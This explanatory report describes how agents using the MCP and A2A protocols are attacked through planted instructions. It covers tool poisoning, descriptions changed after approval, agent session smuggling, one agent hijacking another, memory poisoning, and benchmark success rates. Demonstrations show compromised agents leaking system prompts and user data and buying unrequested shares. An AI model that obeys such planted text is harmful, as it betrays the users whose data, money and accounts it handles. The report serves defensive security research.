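# Delayed and autonomous attacks by compromised AI agents that share protocols

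## Agents, shared protocols and delayed attacks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools and acts on a user's behalf. For example, if a user asks for a meeting with a supplier, the agent searches the calendars, writes to the supplier, reads the reply and books a room. To do this, it must exchange text with a lot of other software. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used shared protocols for these exchanges. These protocols are public rules for messages between agents and tools or between one agent and another.

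Some of the text that agents exchange through shared protocols comes from strangers. A web page or an invoice can contain an instruction addressed to any agent that reads it, and the agent may follow it as though its user had written it. If agents also keep and share notes, the attack may take effect later. One agent may save the instruction and another may read it in the notes weeks later, when nobody is looking at the page it came from. Such attacks are delayed because the hostile text stays in storage until an agent reads it, and autonomous because agents pass it on and act on it without human direction.

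### What an agent reads

A language model keeps no record of its own from one call to the next. Each time it runs, the program around it builds the whole input afresh as a single sequence of text, and the model produces a continuation. For an agent, that sequence usually contains:

- the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's job and its limits;
- the user's request;
- tool descriptions, short texts that explain to the model what each tool does and when to use it;
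- tool results, such as the contents of a file, a web page or an email;
- persistent memory, meaning notes that the agent keeps between sessions and reads again later;
- messages from other agents.

The developer writes the system prompt and the user writes the request, and the agent should obey both. Almost anyone may have written the rest of the text the agent reads.

The model's input, or context, also grows as the agent works. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes this as a feedback loop. At step t, the model uses its context C(t) to form a picture of the situation, which the survey calls a "belief", then makes a plan and chooses an action based on it. The action produces an observation O(t), such as a tool's output, which the program adds to the context, so that C(t+1) = C(t) + O(t). A sentence that the agent read at step 3 is therefore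 still in its input at step 30, unless the program has removed it, and can influence a plan unrelated to the page it came from.

Programs mark where each part of the input begins, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists this training, called Instruction Hierarchy, among the company's defences and describes prompt injection as a hard, open problem. The training makes a model less likely to follow a stray instruction but doesn't guarantee that it won't. With a database, a programmer can send a command and a customer's data through separate slots, and the database never runs what is in the data slot, whereas a language model receives both through the same slot. Citing this difference, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fix the flaw in language models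 as they did in databases.

Better marking would still leave a problem, because users often want an agent to follow text that it finds. "Set up this program as the manual describes" is a sensible request that makes the manual's contents instructions. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction depends on what the user wanted, and users are often vague. OpenAI advises against requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since they make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the model.

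Shi and colleagues go further and argue that no perfect check is possible. Suppose a checker could determine, before any agent ran, whether it would ever take a forbidden action. For any computer program, one could build an agent that ignores outside instructions, runs the program, and takes the forbidden action only if the program finishes. Checking that agent would reveal whether the program ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Shi and colleagues extend the argument to filters meant to decide whether any given input diverts an agent from its purpose. The result matters less in practice because it rules out only a checker that is right about every conceivable agent. A real agent has a limited input and a limited number of steps, and a cautious checker can reject anything it cannot clear. The survey also notes that an agent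 can use the same permission to read mail to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links, which is probably more useful to know than the proof.

### MCP: from agent to tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard that agents use to find and call outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The official guide, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, on the user's machine or on the internet. The host creates a client for each server, a component that holds the connection.

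Before the model calls any tool, the client requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the input format. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one register for the model, though hosts with many servers can load descriptions only as needed. When the model outputs a tool call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. Requests mostly run from host to server, but the descriptions and results that servers send back can influence the model, and an attacker can plant instructions in either.

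Under the architecture principles of the Model Context Protocol, the host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's private text from servers. It does much less to protect the agent from text that servers send, because the host puts text from every server into the same input, where a line from a weather service can affect what the agent does with the mail service.

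Servers can now send more than descriptions and results. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) covers a release that lets a server supply Claude with skills, which are written guidance for longer work. This guidance changes whenever the server's owner updates it. An extension for long-running tasks lets a server return a result well after the request. OpenAI's *MCP Events* documents event subscriptions, which let a server send a message to a fixed address when something happens. These features are useful, but they also bring in more outside text, some of which may arrive when the user hasn't just made a request.

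Use of MCP has grown very quickly. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 700 million downloads of its development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Tool calls are a closer measure of real use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that Claude's directory had over 950 servers and that millions of people used them every day.

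### A2A: from agent to agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, the first stable version came out in March 2026, and since August 2026 it has been hosted by the same organization as MCP. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an ID and a state. Messages carry text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is the task's output.

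Suppose a planning agent needs a driving route. It fetches a route-finding agent's card, normally from a fixed address on that agent's website, and reads the list of skills to judge whether the agent suits the job. Then it sends a message, which usually opens a task. While the task runs, the planning agent can ask for updates at intervals, keep a connection open to receive them, or have them sent to an address of its own. The route-finding agent may finish, fail, refuse, or stop and ask for more input. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes this kind of delegation as happening "without a human brokering the handoff", which is what attracts most users.

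Ghumare explains that A2A hides the remote agent's tools, memory, model and plan from the caller. If a stranger's text has misled the route-finding agent, the planning agent can judge it only by its replies and the finished route. Version 1.0 added signed agent cards, which let a caller check who issued a card, but a signature is not evidence that the agent has read nothing hostile since. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call MCP servers to carry it out.

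It is harder to say how much traffic A2A carries. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations supported it, up from about 50 a year before, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud services. But an organisation can support a standard and send little over it. There is some firmer evidence of use in phones. Huawei uses A2A to connect its assistant Celia to the agents inside apps, as the Agentic AI Foundation reported in August, and Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent.

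### Prompt injection and its look-alikes

Prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In the direct form, the user types the text, usually to get around the developer's rules. In the indirect form, a third party puts it in something that an agent will read while working for someone else. Delayed attacks start from the indirect form, and "planted instruction" here means hostile text placed where an agent will read it. OpenAI gives two examples. In one, hidden text in an apartment listing gets the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of what the user asked for. In the other, an agent is answering the user's overnight email when one message leads it to send the user's bank statements to the attacker. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use the technique on a significant scale.

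A compromised agent is one that has taken up a planted instruction and is acting on it or will do so later. The term can be confused with a model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, have been poisoned. An attacker who slips bad examples into the training data can build in a habit that appears only on a certain cue. Shi and colleagues leave such poisoning out of their survey unless it surfaces in decisions at run time. The separation makes practical sense because the two problems need different fixes. A planted instruction leaves the model itself unchanged, so the agent returns to normal once someone removes the text from everything it reads, though this doesn't undo anything the agent has already sent or paid for. Cleaning an agent's notes doesn't repair poisoned weights, so the owner has to retrain or replace the model.

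Agents also misbehave without an attacker. A model may invent a fact, misread a vague request or take a forbidden shortcut to finish a job. From outside, this can look like an attack, and investigators may need the full record of what the agent read to tell the difference. Shi and colleagues warn that both faulty and hostile replies can cascade from agent to agent, and an invented fact in a shared file will mislead the next reader about as effectively as a planted one. Some controls against delayed attacks should therefore also help with accidental errors, but those that detect hostile wording will not.

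### A delayed attack in a small office

A hypothetical firm uses three AI agents as assistants. One sorts the mail, one organises events and one does the purchasing. Each has its own persistent memory, and all three can read and write to a file of shared notes. A caterer sends the firm a brochure. The last page includes a line asking AI assistants to remember that the firm prefers this caterer for every occasion, although nobody at the firm has ever said so.

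The attack enters the system when an employee asks the mail assistant to summarise the brochure, which puts the line in the assistant's input next to the employee's request. A person who read the whole brochure would probably spot the line, but the employee asked for a summary to avoid reading the brochure.

The mail assistant then writes in the shared notes that the firm has a preferred caterer. This step is storage, and it makes the note a carrier, which is a stored item, such as a memory, file or task list, that can bring planted text back into an agent's input. The note is short, looks like the other notes and no longer mentions the brochure. An employee might catch it at this point if the assistant announces what it saves and the employee reads the announcement.

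For six weeks, no agent does anything odd, so people have nothing to notice. During that time, the employee deletes the brochure and the mail assistant starts hundreds of new sessions. The planted instruction takes effect when a later event or condition, called the trigger, occurs. In this office, the trigger is a request to arrange the summer lunch. In other cases, it might be a date or the arrival of a certain email.

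While preparing the lunch, the events assistant reads the shared notes and copies the preference into its own memory. It then sends the preference in a message to the purchasing assistant. Each time a planted instruction moves from a source to a new agent, it makes one hop. The caterer's line has therefore made three: from the brochure to the mail assistant, from the notes to the events assistant, and from the events assistant to the purchasing assistant. People rarely watch this spread because it happens in files and messages that agents write for one another. Here the instruction lay dormant before most of its spread, but an instruction can also pass through several agents first and then lie dormant in all of them, or never spread at all.

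In the last stage, action, the purchasing assistant places the order. Software makers have put most of their human checkpoints here. OpenAI's agent pauses for confirmation before a purchase, and on sensitive websites a "Watch Mode" stops the work if the user switches to another tab. Under the Model Context Protocol's tool rules, there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" means a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. The rules also leave the design of the user interface to the developer.

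In the office, an employee who gets such a request sees a fairly priced sandwich order from a caterer that the firm's own notes list as preferred. Each of the three assistants acted reasonably given what it read. To find anything wrong, the employee would have to ask where the preference came from, but by now the brochure is gone and the note doesn't mention the brochure.

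## How text in a protocol message becomes an instruction

In the office example, the planted line arrived in a brochure. MCP and A2A open further routes, because much of the text they carry, such as tool descriptions and agent cards, is meant to influence what a model does. The software at either end can check that a message has the right format and, if the developer has set this up, that it comes from the right sender, but whether the agent follows a particular sentence in the message usually depends on the model.

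### Tool descriptions

Tool descriptions usually reach the model before the user asks for anything that involves the tools. The model has little choice but to rely on them, because it has no other account of what a tool does and because honest descriptions also contain many directions, such as looking up a customer's number before requesting an invoice. The user may see the tool's name and a short label in a menu, but probably won't read the full description.

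An attacker who runs a server can hide an instruction among these directions, an attack that security researchers call tool poisoning. The poisoned tool never has to run, because the model reads its description along with all the others. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, includes an example that researchers demonstrated with WhatsApp. An agent was connected to a malicious MCP server and to a trusted one that could read the user's messages. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to expose message data from the trusted server, and the user saw no notice or request for approval. The trusted server was working as designed, since the request came from a client that the user had connected to it.

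*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often such attacks work. The researchers collected 353 tools from 45 live MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to one server's real list, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what inputs. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the planted instruction. The live servers made the tests realistic, but the researchers wrote the poisoned descriptions themselves, with help from language models.

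The benchmark covers 16 models in 20 settings, because four of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses. The rate was 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 34.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b without reasoning.

Turning reasoning on made the Qwen3 models much more vulnerable. The rate rose from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8b version and from 23.7% to 58.5% for the 32b version. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they are better at following instructions. The reasoning results fit this conclusion, but model size predicts vulnerability less reliably. Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller 8b version with reasoning on or off, and Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, was among the most vulnerable at 70.2%. An attack may also fail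 on a weak model only because the model can't carry out the steps.

The models almost never refused to follow the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the text and done what the user asked. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because it is less stealthy, but a malicious server would still receive the call. They attribute the low refusal rates to safety training that targets harmful content. Reading a file or sending an email is normally harmless, so the request doesn't look like something to refuse.

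All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced most of them, so 36.5% isn't an estimate for agents in use at the end of 2026. The tests also used a plain MCP set-up, without the filters and approval prompts that a finished product may add. But the attack texts were fixed in advance, while someone targeting a particular product could keep revising the text until it worked.

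### Descriptions that change after approval

A server's owner can change its descriptions after a user has read them and connected the server. The new description goes into the same place in the model's input, and the user's approval of the old one still applies. According to the NSA, a trusted server's capabilities or access to data can often change without new approval, and users often don't know about the change. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use, so an inspection at installation would have found nothing wrong.

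Honest owners also edit their descriptions to fix errors or add features. If a host asked for approval after every edit, many people would probably start clicking "allow" without reading. Hosts can pin a description so only the approved version reaches the model, but somebody still has to decide whether to approve each new version.

### Tool results

An attacker generally needs control of a server to poison a tool description. A tool result is easier to poison, because even a server the attacker doesn't control will pass on whatever is in the web page, file or email that the agent asked for. The agent needs this text for its task, so it can't simply discard it. The user might see only a note that the agent has read a file, followed by the answer.

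Sometimes the result is another agent's output. The NSA warns that the next agent in a chain may treat that output as a prompt, even though it was meant as content. A summary that quotes a planted instruction could then have the same effect as the original page, while coming from a familiar source.

A model's resistance to attacks through one of these routes is poor evidence that it will resist attacks through another. Wang and colleagues took planted texts from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark for poisoned tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b with reasoning, these texts succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for tool descriptions. A developer who tested only the InjecAgent texts would have wrongly concluded that the model could handle poisoned descriptions.

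### Agent cards and messages inside a session

In A2A, an agent card does much the same job as a tool description in MCP. It describes an agent's skills, and the calling agent has to take that description largely on trust. A hostile owner can put instructions in the card, change a card that was harmless at first, or imitate the name and skills of a well-known agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists these as risks but doesn't measure how often they succeed. The user may never see the card, since the agents find each other.

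A remote agent can send more text after a task has started, for example to ask for further input. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks showed that a malicious remote agent could use these exchanges to slip in its own instructions before returning the expected answer, a technique it named agent session smuggling. The calling agent has reason to cooperate because it chose the remote agent and is working to complete the task.

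In the demonstration, a user's financial assistant consulted a malicious research assistant over A2A. The user asked for news about the AI market, and the financial assistant delegated the request. In the first test, the research assistant replied with a series of innocent-looking questions. By the end, the financial assistant had revealed its system instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second test, the research assistant got it to buy ten shares the user had not requested.

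The user received the news summary in both tests. The researchers could see the exchanges in between because they were using a developer's interface, and Palo Alto Networks expects an ordinary chat window would hide them. The company had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack and found no flaw in A2A itself. The second test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. The two tests show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds.

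Palo Alto Networks argues that MCP is less exposed to gradual attacks of this kind, because MCP servers generally handle each call separately and don't run on AI models. This is broadly true of simple servers, but the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration changed its behaviour after a certain number of uses, and an owner can put a language model behind an MCP tool. The protocols therefore probably differ less than they appear to.

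### When one agent steers another

So far, the attacker has gained only the first agent's abilities. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in 2025, describes small demonstrations in which the attacker gets further by having one agent direct another. In the simplest, a coordinating agent manages one agent that reads web pages but can't run code, and another that runs code. When the user asks for a summary of a page, the web agent reads an instruction planted there and delegates a task to the code agent, which runs the attacker's program.

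Trail of Bits built these systems to illustrate the problem, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. They follow experiments in which Triedman and colleagues hijacked several multi-agent systems. The attacks worked even when individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection, and even when an agent had recognised the text as unsafe. An agent can recognise unsafe text and still pass it on, because blocking it is a separate task that the system may not have assigned to any agent.

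In another demonstration, a model runs a security check on everything that comes in from the web. The designer assumed that hostile text could come only from the web, so the check misses an attack that arrives by another route. Trail of Bits recommends putting such controls in the software that coordinates the agents, where they can cover every route and no agent can bypass them by persuasion.

Google's staff used a similar arrangement of agents to help run the public GitHub repository for the Python version of the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a weakness in these agents. Anyone could propose a change to the code, and a triage agent with few powers would read the proposal, label it and leave a comment. Other agents had greater powers but took orders only through comments by trusted people, such as the project's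 collaborators.

The triage agent, however, posted its comments from an ordinary user account that Google had given collaborator status. A stranger could therefore write a proposal that led the triage agent to post an instruction to one of the more powerful agents, which would accept it as coming from a collaborator.

Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, tested this in a replica of the set-up. The triage agent ignored the first attempts and followed a later one. An attacker who got this far could edit other people's comments, change labels and post approvals in the name of the review software. These changes could fake a record of a person asking for a review and the code passing it. Google received the report in June 2026, acknowledged the finding and hardened the repository, but paid no reward because a maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code.

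Shortly after the first discovery, Google added new automation with the same weakness to the repository. One agent analysed problems that members of the public reported, and another wrote code to fix them when a collaborator told it to. The first agent's account again counted as a collaborator. This time the consequences could have been worse, because the second agent ran on a machine that held the account's access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin could not tell from outside how much access either credential would give.

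OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, records that Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws. The title is a little misleading because the weakness was in the automation around the repository. Using the kit to build an agent did not in itself expose anyone to it.

In this case, Google controlled every agent in its repository, but strangers could write the text that one of them read. This complicates Palo Alto Networks' view that the risk is lower when a single administrator controls all the agents, as is common with ADK.

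### Five organisations with the same server flaw

Trust can also fail between an agent and the server it calls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. They were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported the flaw to all five.

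Some MCP tools fetch a web address that the agent supplies. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can make the server contact machines inside the organisation's network that outsiders normally can't reach. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. The server depends on the agent to vet the address, but the agent may have taken it from a stranger's text.

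Google's fix gave its database server lists of allowed and blocked network addresses, and protection against addresses that change their destination after a check. A public advisory confirms this, rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10 and credits Mohiuddin. The evidence for the other four is his own account. He says JPMorgan had a documentation server with two tools that fetched pages. One checked addresses against an approved list, and the other fetched any address. He says the bank's security team confirmed the finding and deployed a fix, and that Weaviate limited the addresses in one module's settings to Google's own services. Mohiuddin also told Stanciuc's readers of five US federal servers with findings still open, including one that handles veterans' claims.

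Mohiuddin also makes a broader argument about trust between agents, which is easy to confuse with these repairs. It appears in a June draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops internet standards, where he is listed as Syed. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes "protocol pivoting", in which an attack crosses from one protocol to another. A planted instruction first leads an agent to use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust placed in the first and may deal with an outside company in the first agent's name.

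The five fixes confirm a weakness that could serve as the MCP step in such an attack, but they don't show that the later steps work. Syed presents the full sequence as a subject for further analysis, and tested the scanner that looks for these flaws only on servers built for the test. The draft cites the tool-poisoning benchmark as evidence from production servers, but that benchmark tested how models respond to poisoned descriptions.

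In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no code in common would make the same mistake if the problem was structural, and he regards the fixes as confirmation. They are decent evidence of a shared habit. JPMorgan, for example, adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the error didn't come from there. But request forgery was a familiar problem in web software long before agents, and five matches are less surprising if he examined many servers.

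### A new attack, or prompt injection with more steps?

Security researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Lisichkin calls the Google case the first practical exploitation of one agent through another in a production system, and argues that such attacks were impossible before agents existed. Palo Alto Networks also presents session smuggling as a new technique. An attacker who poisons a document gets one fixed attempt, but a malicious agent can hold a conversation and adjust its approach to the replies.

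Trail of Bits treats the hijacking of multi-agent systems as a variant of prompt injection and an instance of the confused deputy problem, a term computer scientists have used since 1988 for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) similarly describes tool poisoning as a way to deliver prompt injection. It notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks prompt injection first among the vulnerabilities of applications built on language models.

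The second view seems right about where the attacks come from. In each demonstration, a model follows text it should have treated as data, and an agent that never did this would give the attacker no way to start. "More steps" also seem to help the defender. If two agents each independently follow a planted instruction one time in three, both will follow it one time in nine.

The Google case shows the flaw in that calculation, because the second agent did not have to be fooled. It received an order in the proper form from an account that was entitled to give one, so the extra step gave the attacker more power at almost no extra risk of failure. Training that agent to resist stray instructions would not have helped much, because this instruction was legitimate under the agent's own rules. The components of the attack may be old, but a defender who protects each agent separately will miss it.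 The NSA similarly considers traditional controls, including authentication and input checks, necessary but inadequate for systems in which one agent assumes that another's output is valid.

The common cause is that these systems check each agent's permissions separately, even though agents can influence one another. The financial assistant was allowed to buy shares, and the code agent was allowed to run programs. In Google's repository, the triage agent was allowed to comment, and its account was allowed to give orders. A stranger could not give those orders but could write text that the triage agent would read, and no check traced the resulting order back to that text.

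## How a planted instruction waits and takes effect later

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so a planted instruction can wait only if some program saves it and later puts it back into an agent's input. Many agents now include such a program so that users don't have to explain the same project repeatedly. Security researchers call the abuse of these programs memory poisoning. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives OWASP's definition as persistent corruption of an agent's memory that influences its later decisions.

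For the attack to work, an agent has to store the text, and an agent in a later session has to retrieve it and act on it. Any of these three steps can fail while the others succeed. The papers' terms can mislead because "retrieval success" means in one benchmark that the agent's input included the stored text and in another that the text changed what the agent did.

### How text gets into memory

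Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which an agent comes to write a long-term memory:

- Something in the input tells the agent to remember a statement, and the agent saves it as worded.
- The developer's system prompt tells the agent to save whatever seems useful, and the model decides what qualifies.
- A conversation ends or grows too long, and the model condenses it into a summary that goes into memory.
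- The agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a skill that it can use again.

Only the first of these routes needs text that looks like a command. A false claim stated neutrally on a web page can enter memory through the others just because it looks worth keeping.

An agent's memory may store facts, records of past tasks, or procedures. Dash and colleagues consider procedures the most serious target because the agent follows them step by step. Some agents also revise a procedure after each use and treat any step that ran without an error as proven, so a planted step can become more entrenched with each repetition.

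### How it comes back

Some programs load memory automatically. The coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) read certain instruction files at the start of every session, so a line planted in one of them is present whatever the user asks for. Other programs search the memory store for notes that resemble the user's request and load only those. A planted line about invoices then stays out of the input until a user's request mentions an invoice and triggers its retrieval.

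An attacker can also write a trigger into the text. Dash and colleagues describe a type of attack in which the agent saves the planted memory only after the user gives an everyday reply such as "yes". *SuperLocalMemory* cites a similar demonstration against Google's Gemini, in which a delayed tool call made malicious instructions persist across sessions.

A planted instruction can take effect without a request from a user. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes office assistants that stay idle until an email, a calendar invitation or a scheduled event activates them. *ZoneClaw* (2026) compared scheduled sessions with sessions that a user started, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 through four attack scenarios with 15 trials of each. The attacks succeeded in 53% to 100% of scheduled trials and 67% to 100% of user-started trials. With so few trials, it is hard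 to tell whether the two kinds of session differ. Scheduling probably doesn't make the model easier to mislead, but it removes the user who might have noticed something odd.

Whichever way the text returns, the agent now reads it as its own note. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a help-desk agent that reads a support log. A stranger has written in the log that a user called Bob is an administrator, and the agent records this in its memory. In a later session, the agent gives Bob's requests extra trust because of its own record, and the stranger's email address no longer appears anywhere.

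### What different memory systems keep

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how five open-source memory systems handle the same kind of planted text. In each run, an agent worked through a series of tasks in separate sessions that shared one memory. The researchers added the text once, to a tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Most of the tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

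Four systems stored at least part of the planted text in 98% or 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract short facts from each session, did so in only 61%. Torres and colleagues found the same pattern in a different set of five designs. Agents stored the planted text 98% of the time on average, and only the two designs that rewrite their input before saving it, Mem0 and ExpeL, ever lost any. Rewriting removed some of the planted text even though neither system checks for attacks.

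The systems differed more in how often they recalled the planted text. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved it in 90% of later sessions, compared with 33% for Graphiti. Graphiti stores sessions fairly completely but answers a search with short statements about how things are related. In one run that the researchers inspected, it had stored the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out. The agent was safe in that session, though a different search might have found the text.

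Agents acted on the planted text in 8% to 21% of later tasks. When the researchers refined the text against each of the five memory systems, the rate rose in all of them, with the largest increase in Letta, from 15% to 46%. Letta's recall of the text rose only from 65% to 72%, so most of the increase came from agents obeying the text more often once they recalled it.

Some runs lasted up to 60 sessions. In four of the systems, the effect faded over time, mainly because they retrieved the planted text less often. In Letta, which keeps a small core memory in context at all times, the planted text still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

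When the researchers filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, Letta's recall fell from 56% to 8%, and its agent acted on the text in none of the later tasks. The other systems also resisted the attack better than before, but not completely. With Memora, the agent acted on the text in 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs included at least one such task. A user would probably care about the 45% figure.

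Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned* warns that one widely quoted storage rate of over 95% came from agents with empty memories. It adds that researchers found in January 2026 that existing legitimate memories make such attacks much less effective. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that these memories protect the agent mainly at recall, when the planted text has to compete with many other notes. A full memory hardly affected whether the text was stored.

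### False memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the whole sequence. The attacker in this study controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant, with no access to the user's memory and no part in later conversations.

The researchers paired documents, such as news articles, court filings and code, with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 about how an agent should do its work. A user then asked an ordinary question about the document. The attack counted as successful only if the assistant saved a memory with the intended meaning, as judged by another language model.

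When the assistant itself decided what to save, it stored the false memories at these rates:

| Model | About the user | About the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |

The researchers used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents, so these rates apply to a well-prepared attacker. A simpler attack from earlier research planted memories about the user less than 5% of the time on the GPT and Claude models, but 62% to 79% of the time on the other three.

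Models also differed in what they told the user after a failed attack. In the tests with memories about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly rejected the planted request in 42% of the cases where it saved nothing. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4% and otherwise nearly always answered the question without comment. The attack fails either way, but a user who isn't warned still has the hostile document and may well give it to another assistant.

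Some products use a separate program to decide what to save. In the researchers' version, this program saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document, so a false memory had to appear in the reply before it could be saved. Storage rates fell for every model, though the program still saved 75% of the false memories about the user when GPT-5.5 was the assistant. Across all six assistants, the rate was 24% when Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the memory program and 64% when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did.

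Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on commercial chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of them. The researchers had chosen attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result confirms that the laboratory set-up resembles the real products but doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

To test whether the false memories had an effect later, the researchers mixed 400 of them with harmless ones and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were on a related subject. For these, a language model used to select relevant memories chose the false one at least 90% of the time. Once the false memory was in the input, it influenced 42% to 85% of conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of agents' tasks. For unrelated requests, the figures were at most 6% for conversations and 17% for tasks.

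According to the researchers, a false memory works best when it looks like useful background to the job, because an agent can then follow it while doing what the user asked. Better personalisation may therefore be hard to separate from greater exposure to attack, since the model is using the memory as its developers intended.

The method of recall mattered most for unrelated requests. When a language model chose which notes to recall, it brought back memories about the agent's work in less than 20% of these sessions. A similarity search that always returned a fixed number of notes, however poor the match, brought them back in at least 98%.

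### How the three rates multiply

For an attack to succeed, the agent must store the text, recall it, and act on it. The chance of success is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given that the previous one happened. Pulipaka and colleagues calculated this for one fixed attack on five of the models. The figures below are for memories about the agent's work, followed by a related request.

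| Model | Stored | Recalled, if stored | Acted on, if recalled | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 96.9% | 95.2% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 81.5% | 66.0% |

For GPT-5.4, the attack succeeds 63% of the time (0.810 × 0.901 × 0.863 = 0.630), so more than a third of attacks fail even though each of the three rates is above 80%. With an unrelated request, it succeeds only 3% of the time (0.790 × 0.139 × 0.273 = 0.030), although the agent stores the false memory almost as often.

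Claude Sonnet 4.6 got nearly all its protection from refusing to store the text. Its two rates of 100% are based on only three stored memories. When the researchers put false memories into its input directly, it acted on 60% of those that were relevant to the task. Its total of 3% would therefore understate the risk to someone whose notes had been poisoned another way, such as by a less careful model that writes to the same memory.

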